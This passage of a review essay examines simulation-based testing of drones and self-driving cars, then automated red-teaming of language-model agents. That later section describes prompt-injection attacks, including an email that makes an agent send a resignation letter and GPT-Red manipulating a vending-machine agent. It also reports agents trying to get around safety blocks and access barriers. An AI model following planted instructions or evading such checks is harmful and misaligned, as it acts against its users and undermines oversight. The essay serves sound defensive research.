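The researchers also knew where to look for faults. HIFuzz had already found that the application could ignore a pilot's commands and compete with the pilot for control of the drone. The team first wrote SaFUZZ's oracle in the summer of 2024, around the time the developers were fixing the landing command. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it means the comparison is between a search aimed at one type of fault and developers responsible for the whole system.

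SaFUZZ has been tested on only one program, whereas the 150 fuzzing papers reviewed in *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) tested new fuzzers on 8.9 programs on average. The guidelines discussed in *SoK* also call for comparing a new fuzzer with a reasonable alternative, but Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that they compared SaFUZZ only with the developers' record. An obvious alternative would be a handwritten test for each pair of mission state and pilot command, using the same oracle. The first specification has five states and four pilot actions, so this would take only 20 tests. One of them would request Position mode during take-off, and with a short delay it would expose the fault. If such tests caught most of the failures, SaFUZZ's results would be due more to the oracle and the list of combinations than to random timing.

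### Using language models to search the autopilot

A single decision tree can only check for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had language models decide what to check for each suspected fault in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. One model reads related pieces of code and suggests a fault, a second writes and runs a simulator test for it, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

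The first model generated 428 possible faults. The system dropped 235 because they depended on equipment the simulator could not represent, such as camera mounts and winches. It tested the other 193 and reported 147 as likely faults. Two experts rejected 40 of these and merged duplicates, leaving 105 previously unknown faults. The false alarm rate was therefore about 27%, much the same as SaFUZZ's three in 11. Some false alarms occurred because the model classified a change still in progress as a permanent failure, although later entries in the same log showed the drone completing it.

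Describing the suspected fault to the model that checked the logs reduced its false alarms. Liang and colleagues tested the model on 50 logs, half of them from confirmed faults. With the description, it caught 19 of the 25 faults and raised three false alarms, compared with 18 faults and 11 false alarms without it. Even with the description, the model missed about a quarter of the faults, so a pass from this system is not strong evidence that the suspected fault is absent.

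One of the faults is a version of the ignored pilot request that is harder to detect. When an operator pauses a mission, PX4 can switch to Hold mode while the drone keeps flying to the next waypoint, because one part of the software has recorded the pause and another is still using the old target. An oracle that checks only the mode would pass this run. The operator would also see the correct mode on the screen and could lose seconds before noticing that the drone had not stopped.

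More than half of the faults, 57 of the 105, are in how the autopilots handle the contents of commands. For example, PX4 accepts a circular flight boundary with a negative radius. This is a defect, but its importance depends on how likely an operator or another program is to send such a command, which Liang and colleagues do not estimate. They also ran all their tests in simulation. This matters because several of their most serious examples involve drones entering no-fly zones, and SaFUZZ's simulated geofence failures did not recur in real flight.

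## Simulated failures of self-driving cars and whether they are real

Two of the drone failures that SaFUZZ found in simulation did not recur in real flight, possibly because the simulator modelled geofences poorly. Engineers testing self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale, because a search can produce hundreds of simulated failures in a few hours. Before spending a week on one, an engineer would want to know whether it would happen to a real car and whether the car could have avoided it.

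*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, where a simulator shows a failure that would not happen on the road, from false confidence, where it misses one that would. The review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and 76% of them try to narrow it. But only 61 measure the gap in more than one way, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images don't necessarily make a simulator's test results more reliable.

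### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated cases with a real car. Fremont, who had led the TaxiNet study, did this with another team in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). They tested a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The team built a detailed copy of the site in the LGSVL simulator and searched it for failures with Scenic and VerifAI, the tools used on TaxiNet.

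In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then carries on. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds). A run failed if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and 0.95 metres from the side, so a pedestrian at this limit could be almost touching the bumper or about a metre and a half from the door.

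About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases failed. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but had settings close to those of failing cases, and two that had passed and had only passing cases nearby. In the track tests, a pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Unsafe runs on the track | Closest distances on the track |
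|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed 1 | 2.23 m | 2 of 4 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| Failed 2 | 1.91 m | 3 of 4 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| Passed, near failures 1 | 4.05 m | 0 of 2 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| Passed, near failures 2 | 4.78 m | 0 of 5 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| Passed, near failures 3 | 5.85 m | 1 of 3 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| Passed, far from failures 1 | 5.45 m | 0 of 3 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| Passed, far from failures 2 | 5.95 m | 0 of 2 | 6.36–9.00 m |

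The simulated failures were unsafe in five of eight track runs (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If the 23 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time, so the simulator was a useful guide to which cases were dangerous. But the percentages are very rough. The 62.5% comes from only two test cases. The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is about 24% to 91%, even before accounting for the dependence between the four runs of the same case.

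Only one case that passed in simulation became unsafe on the track. The simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the cases the team considered robustly safe, but the settings were close to those of cases that failed. This single run suggests that engineers choosing which passes to check on a track should look at the results of cases with similar settings as well as the miss distance.

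### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The pulley could not start automatically when the car reached a certain point, so the team started a countdown when the car moved off, then released the dummy by hand. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. Another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, was too hard to stage with this equipment, so the team could not check whether those failures were real.

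Other differences came from the simulator. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, returned fewer points than the real one, its images were artificial, and Apollo ran on different computers. The team simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timings from those runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The five simulations of a single run also differed from each other. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

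The team replayed the logs of the six unsafe track runs and found a likely cause for each. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first. The first failing case produced the detection failure in one run and the switching in another, so repeated failures in the same case can have different causes. An engineer who fixed the detection problem and repeated the case could still see the car fail, and might wrongly conclude that the fix had not worked.

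The study did not go on to repair Apollo. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and another half-day was enough for about 25 runs. No team can check hundreds of simulated failures this way, so the search has to narrow them to a few that are worth testing on the track.

### When two simulators disagree

An easier check is to run the failing case in a second simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this for three lane-keeping systems in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. On one 70-metre road with three bends, one system kept the car in its lane in one simulator but not in two others. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in other simulators.

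The researchers then ran every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favoured roads where the car did badly in both. This raised the share to 70%, though it ranged from 25% to 99% depending on the simulators and driving system. Two simulators can also be wrong in the same way, so a failure that appears in both is more credible but might still not happen on a real road.

High overall agreement between simulators can be misleading too. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten. A search looks for failures, so the overall agreement rate is little help in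 judging how far to trust the ones it finds.

SimFusion uses a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. When the classifier predicts agreement, SimFusion runs the scenario in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In an emergency braking scenario, three-hour searches with only the fast simulator found an average of 17 failures that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches with only the detailed simulator found 76, and SimFusion found 247. SimFusion still missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. Passing the fast simulator gave false confidence in those scenarios, and the detailed simulator used to check them only approximates the road.

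*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small physical vehicle to compare pure simulation, two mixtures of real and simulated parts, and fully physical tests. Replacing one part at a time helps show whether a mismatch between simulation and reality comes from the sensors, the vehicle's movement or the driving software's behaviour.

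### Tests that pass and fail without any change

Driving systems commonly behave differently in repeated simulations, as Apollo did. Testers call a test flaky if the same software sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied such tests in driving simulators in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator and its image rendering.

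Flakiness makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. A scenario that fails in one run out of five will pass a single retest 80% of the time even if the software is unchanged. An engineer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail again. The engineer should therefore measure how often a scenario fails before the repair, and repeat it enough times afterwards to detect a change. Flaky results can also come from the driving software rather than the simulator. If small timing differences determine whether the car yields to a pedestrian, the software has a weakness worth repairing.

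### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Some physically possible failures can be of little use to an engineer. The unavoidable collisions that Mei and colleagues tried to keep out of training are also a poor guide to redesign. If another car swerves into the tested car and leaves it a third of a second to react, no change to the braking or steering software would prevent the collision, and the only remedy might be to drive much more slowly whenever another car is nearby. A search rewarded for every collision will find many cases like this, because it is easier to make another car hit the tested car than to expose a mistake in the tested car's driving.

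Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to filter out collisions that a careful driver could not have avoided. They keep the attacking car's path fixed and replace the tested system with a model of a careful and competent driver, based on a UN regulation for automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the collision to the tested system. The model avoided only 7%, 21% and 45% of the collisions produced by three earlier methods. It avoided 89% of those produced by the researchers' own method, which they designed to produce avoidable collisions.

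The model driver can only brake, so it is a poor test of conflicts that call for steering. At roundabouts, the share for the new method fell to 57.5%. The choice of model also affects the results, with three versions giving 21%, 36% and 15% for the same older method.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simpler rule. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance,

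*d* = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car needs 18.8 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and a delay of half a second would add 7.5 metres. With this rule, the avoidable share of the collisions their tool found was 40% in one set-up and 80% in another, which differed in how the tested car chose its speed. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence of a correctable fault.

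Either rule is a reasonable way to decide which failures to look at first, but neither justifies deleting the rest. A collision that is unavoidable two seconds beforehand may have been easy to prevent five seconds earlier, by slowing down or leaving a larger gap. The case with the hesitant pedestrian needs less of this analysis, because the car passed 98% of the simulated cases in the same scenario.

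Realism also depends on how the other road users behave. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) notes that simulated pedestrians designed to cause failures often behave in exaggerated, unrealistic ways. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) trained groups of cars to surround the tested car. Five experienced testers rated the realism of the resulting failures, and the median was above 4 out of 5 in every type of scenario. In one case they found unrealistic, a car seemed to block the tested car deliberately, but it was crawling because the tool's own safety rule had made it brake for a crash ahead. *RCG* (2025) bases its attacking cars on real crashes, which led to more near misses and more collisions that the tested car initiated. These are more useful to an engineer, even though the scenarios were less extreme.

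### Waymo's feedback loop and the school buses

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses driving failures to train its cars. An AI system called the Critic reviews records of the cars' driving and flags poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives and uses them to train the Driver, the system that controls the car. It tests the new Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed, and releases it only if it passes a separate safety review. Waymo uses a similar but faster loop for simulated failures, training the Driver in the simulator and using the Critic to score the results.

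Most of this is assertion. The account gives no figures for how many flagged events led to a change, how many repairs failed their retests, or how often a repair that worked in simulation also worked on the road. Waymo documents the outcome much better. In 2025, its researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but it doesn't show how much the feedback loop contributed. The Driver, the simulator and the Critic also build on the same underlying AI model, so they could all miss the same problems.

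One failure came to light on the road, when a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, then opened an investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because it could let them drive past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo had already updated the cars by 17 November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty illegal passes that autumn and said some came after the update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

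Nobody reported an injury, but cameras on the buses repeatedly recorded the car breaking a written traffic rule. Stopping for a school bus is not an obscure combination of conditions. The car also passed stopped buses after the update, which suggests that the first repair did not cover every case. An engineer therefore needs to check whether a successful retest in simulation holds on the road, just as with a simulated failure.

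### Repeated search and redesign under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality". A camera that works exactly as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun is a typical example. The standard divides the scenarios a car could meet into four groups:

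| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers redesign the system or restrict its use, then retest | Engineers keep checking that this remains true |
| Unknown | Engineers search for these scenarios | These do no harm, but nobody can yet rely on them |

The search at GoMentum turned an unknown hazardous scenario for Apollo into a known one, in which a pedestrian sets off after 10.5 seconds, walks 4.5 metres and hesitates for 2.7 seconds. If engineers had then changed the software and shown that the car yielded reliably, the scenario would have been both known and not hazardous. Under ISO 21448, engineers return to the specification and the hazard analysis after such a change, because it may create new hazards elsewhere. They repeat the cycle until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards once the car is in use.

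A simulator's mistakes lead engineers to misclassify scenarios. A false alarm adds a harmless scenario to the known hazards, which wastes time until somebody checks it. False confidence is worse, because engineers record a dangerous scenario as safe and may not look at it again. Showing that few unknown hazards remain is the hardest part, because there is no way to count the hazards a search has missed, and driving enough miles to prove it statistically would take impractically long.

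### Tying the evidence to a safety case under UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe. Each claim must rest on narrower claims or on evidence. The standard lists topics the argument has to cover and calls for independent assessment, much as an applicant using the Overarching Properties has to persuade a certification authority. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate.

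Suppose a developer claims that a car yields to pedestrians who hesitate. Passing simulations support this claim only if a second claim also holds, that a car that passes in this simulator would also pass on the road. The track study is rather weak evidence for the second claim, since one of its 15 runs contradicted it. Stating the two claims separately stops the developer from trying to make up for a doubtful simulator by running more simulations.

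UL 4600 also asks developers to choose measurements, which it calls safety performance indicators, that would reveal a false claim after release. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters. If that rate exceeds its limit, the developer has to correct both the argument and the software, and find out why the earlier evidence seemed convincing.

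### What development teams report

Few teams publish their internal practice, so surveys and interviews are the main way to learn about it. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood et al., 2025) reports a survey of developers in several industries on how they tested autonomous components, how they monitored them in use and what bugs they had. The 110 usable responses date from April to June 2019, before UL 4600 or the full version of ISO 21448 had appeared, so they provide a baseline for that period. The researchers are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

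For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries about current testing practice in driving. The researchers already knew seven of the nine or had met them through earlier projects with industry, so the experts may not be typical. Nearly all described moving from simulation to tests with real hardware and then to whole vehicles, and going back to earlier stages as the software changed. One pointed out that simulation can be enough to test some functions but will not reveal hardware faults or communication delays.

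The interviewees' doubts largely match the research. They were unsure whether their scenarios covered enough, whether the simulator matched real driving closely enough, and whether they could observe enough of a test to explain its result. They had partial remedies, but Song and colleagues found that the teams still lacked a convincing way to decide when they had tested enough.

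## Automated attackers in the training of language-model agents

Waymo trains its cars on driving failures that another AI system has flagged. OpenAI does something similar with language-model agents and has published far more figures about the results. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses and carries out actions such as opening web pages, running code or sending emails.

Language-model agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent receives its user's instructions, web pages and emails all as text, so it may mistake instructions planted in an email for its user's and carry them out. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. An attack is indirect if the planted instructions arrive in outside material such as an email, and direct if they come through the chat itself and are meant to override the developer's rules.

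The disturbances in the cases so far were accidents, such as a hesitant pedestrian or two waypoints entered too close together, so it made sense to ask how often they would happen. A prompt injection is deliberate, and an input that would never occur by chance can become common once one attacker finds that it works. Its likelihood in ordinary use is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

### Hardening the Atlas browser agent

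Atlas, OpenAI's web browser released in October 2025, includes an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for the agent's failures by using a second language model to attack it. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks succeeded.

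Before settling on an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on material containing the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, usually several times. The record guides the search as a miss distance would, but with much more detail than a single number. It also gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over real attackers, because OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

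In OpenAI's example, the attacker has put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker can make an agent carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

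When OpenAI finds a new kind of attack, it trains an updated agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. It also uses records of the attacks to improve the safeguards around the agent, such as monitoring and the safety instructions given with each task. One such discovery led to the update OpenAI described in December 2025, which gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the update helped.

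OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes a more sceptical view from Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido. Eriksen thinks such testing catches obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem, which is that agents still lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's advice to users partly supports this view. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of any site it does not need. An agent that is logged out of the user's email cannot send a resignation letter from it, even if an attacker fools the agent.

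### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger attacker for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how they built it from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

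GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that attacker and defenders trained at the same time. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. The training program chose a defender, an ordinary task for it, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email.
2. It gave GPT-Red a goal, such as extracting simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tried drafts on the defender and submitted a final attack.
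4. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earned nothing.
5. The defender did its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earned a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted and finished the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

GPT-Red's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when GPT-Red found another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the search of the flight management system kept returning to waypoints close together. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by using many defenders with different weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one model did not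 always work on the other eight.

The finished attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. The researchers also had it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition that were not part of the attacker's training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-Red is better than people in every way, since people may think of kinds of attack that it would not try.

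GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then used its attack on the live system. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Like the track tests of Apollo, this shows that at least some failures found in simulation also happen in the real system.

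### Training on failures that nobody has diagnosed

In the earlier cases, a person usually studied a failure before anyone tried to fix it, as the TaxiNet testers did with the aircraft's shadow. With GPT-Red, a successful attack can go straight into the next model's training, where the model is rewarded for ignoring it, and nobody needs to know why the attack worked.

Automated attackers make testing and retraining much faster. Human testers find useful failures, but OpenAI notes that they cannot find enough of them, or a wide enough variety, to train a model. In self-play, retesting is also automatic, because the attacker immediately attacks the updated defender.

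Diagnosing failures also catches mistakes in the test oracle. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender's rules prohibited symbols and pictograms, and the automatic check counted an ordinary reply in Chinese as a violation. They say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. SaFUZZ's reviewers caught similar false alarms. If nobody reviews a false failure before it enters training, the model could learn to avoid something harmless, such as answering in Chinese.

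A diagnosis may also show that retraining is the wrong repair. An engineer who investigated the vending machine failures might decide to have ordinary code check who is allowed to change a price, which would stop the attack even if the model still tried to make the change. OpenAI reported the vending machine's weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

The bigger worry is that the model learns to recognise the attacker's patterns rather than not to take instructions from third parties. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attacks in a limited training set, which leaves them vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Training on found failures can also make a system worse, as TaxiNet did worse overall after extra training on the runway crossing.

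### GPT-5.6 on attacks that OpenAI held back

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on Sol. But GPT-Red also supplied attacks for Sol's training, so Sol may have learned to resist only the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

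Wallace and colleagues ranked indirect attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding tasks out of training altogether. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. Since the researchers had picked attacks that worked well on earlier models, this is decent evidence that some resistance carries over to new tasks and stronger attacks. But GPT-Red wrote both the training and the test attacks. If they share patterns, the test cannot detect whether GPT-5.6 relies on those patterns to resist them.

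The human attacks from the 2025 competition don't have this problem, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic grader counted one as a success, but a person checked it and found that it had failed. However, these attacks were fixed texts written for older models. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could adapt them to GPT-5.6, just under 4% succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that carefully worded safety instructions could block a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

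A model can also resist attacks by refusing to do much. The defender's reward discourages this because it depends on the defender finishing its original task. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and that the model's general capabilities did not suffer. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible given how the reward works.

### Tests by people outside OpenAI

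Better evidence on whether the resistance is general comes from public competitions that Gray Swan, a security company, runs with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

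Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from these competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on this benchmark that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, published in July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against weaker forerunners of GPT-Red, so these results don't show that training against automated attackers is useless. But they do show that the most expensive step so far made almost no difference on this benchmark.

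The three versions of GPT-5.6 also rank in opposite orders on the two companies' figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for indirect attacks:

| Model | OpenAI's test: attempts that succeeded | Gray Swan's benchmark: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
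| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna, a smaller model than Sol, does best on OpenAI's test and by far the worst on Gray Swan's. This would be expected if all three models had learned to resist GPT-Red's typical attacks about equally well, but the more capable ones had learned more about resisting attacks in general. The results don't prove this, because the tests use different scenarios and the models' scores on OpenAI's test differ by less than a percentage point. But a developer who chose among the models using only OpenAI's test would probably have picked the wrong one.

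A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the actual rate. Sol's failures must therefore be concentrated in certain scenarios, or certain attacks must fail repeatedly. Someone should examine those scenarios for what they have in common, which automated training does not do.

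In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), other researchers trained their own attackers against Luna and Terra, using only tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. The attackers also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, and on a second benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Training an attacker whose methods carry over to other tasks evidently does not require OpenAI's resources or GPT-Red itself.

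OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the next model, released in September, for which the company continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach. On OpenAI's indirect test, the share of successful attempts fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026, and the chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. Sol's 27.0% is higher than its figure in Anthropic's results, presumably because the attacks or the set-up differed.

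The gap between eighteenfold and threefold exaggerates the difference between the tests. A scenario that used to fail almost every time may still fail at least once in 15 attempts after a large improvement, so a 15-attempt score falls more slowly. However, the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled, which may account for some of its improvement. Astra's resistance seems to extend well beyond GPT-Red's attacks, though probably less far than OpenAI's internal score suggests.

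On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5 was more robust than OpenAI's models, with a 15-attempt score of 2.0% in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent. The headline is optimistic, because Anthropic ran those browser tests itself, on its own model in its own software, and Gray Swan's attacks still sometimes worked.

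### Experiments that control what the model has seen

Outsiders cannot check exactly which attacks a company used in training. In smaller experiments, researchers choose the training attacks themselves, so they can test directly whether resistance carries over to other attacks.

*ToolHazard* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on three types of indirect attack and tested it on three others. This training reduced the success rate of the unfamiliar attacks from 37.19% to 26.92%. Training on all six types reduced it only slightly further, to 25.45%, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on having seen that type of attack. This is good evidence that a model can learn more than the patterns of the particular attacks it trains on. But about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded after training on all six types, so more variety in the training attacks would not have been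 enough to stop them.

*SecPO* (2026) goes further by training a model only on instruction-following examples, with no agent tasks, and then testing it on multi-step agent tasks. No attacks from two fixed sets succeeded, while 2.2% and 4.8% succeeded against an earlier defence. *CoDeL* (2026) used adaptive attackers and trained its defender against an attacker that evolved along with it. On two sets of adaptive attacks that the defender had never seen, 8.1% and 12.4% succeeded, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best alternative. Both sets use the same underlying benchmark as the defender's training, so the defender faced new attacks in a familiar setting.

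The gains look smaller against a stronger attacker. For *AdvSim2Real* (2026), researchers trained a web-browsing agent against a series of learned attackers. They then replaced these with Kimi-K3, a leading Chinese model that had played no part in training:

| Agent and attacker | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Before this training, no attack | 74.89% |
| Before this training, learned attackers | 48.07% |
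| Before this training, Kimi-K3 | 23.00% |
| After one round of training, Kimi-K3 | 29.67% |
| After three rounds of training, Kimi-K3 | 30.72% |

The training helped against an unfamiliar attacker, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, and the agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks. The training attackers did much less damage than Kimi-K3, so testing against them alone would have made the agent look far safer than it was.

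### Keeping some tests out of training

Some of OpenAI's older tests have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, includes a test with attacks that arrive through connected services such as email. Four models, from GPT-5.3 Instant to the August version of Sol, scored 0.998 or 1.000. The company dropped this test and a similar one from its report on Astra, and says Astra has also saturated the direct-attack tests, scoring 99.99%. A near-perfect score on an old test mainly shows that the model still resists the attacks that earlier models resisted.

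OpenAI also changed how it separates test attacks from training data. For Astra, it tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help that a model should refuse. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. Another test used attackers that could adapt over several messages. None of these had been used in training, and all were quite different from those that had. This is a stronger check than splitting one attacker's output between training and testing, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, because a model cannot pass simply by recognising patterns in the training attacker's prompts.

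The safest way to keep a test out of training is to write it after training has finished. OpenAI did this for some tests of whether a model respects restrictions. In one test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as an error denying it access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both tests measure much the same kind of restraint, so a developer that had written only the first would have judged Astra far too favourably. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

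Attacks that OpenAI has already found remain useful as regression tests. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also runs new searches with its latest attackers. This is close to the separation that Paul and colleagues recommend for aircraft, except that the same company controls both sides.

External tests also become less useful over time. After the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attack data for its own models. This helps the company repair its models, but once it has trained on an attack, it can no longer use that attack as an unseen test. Gray Swan therefore keeps running new competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Reflection and other AI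 companies also sponsor a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use.

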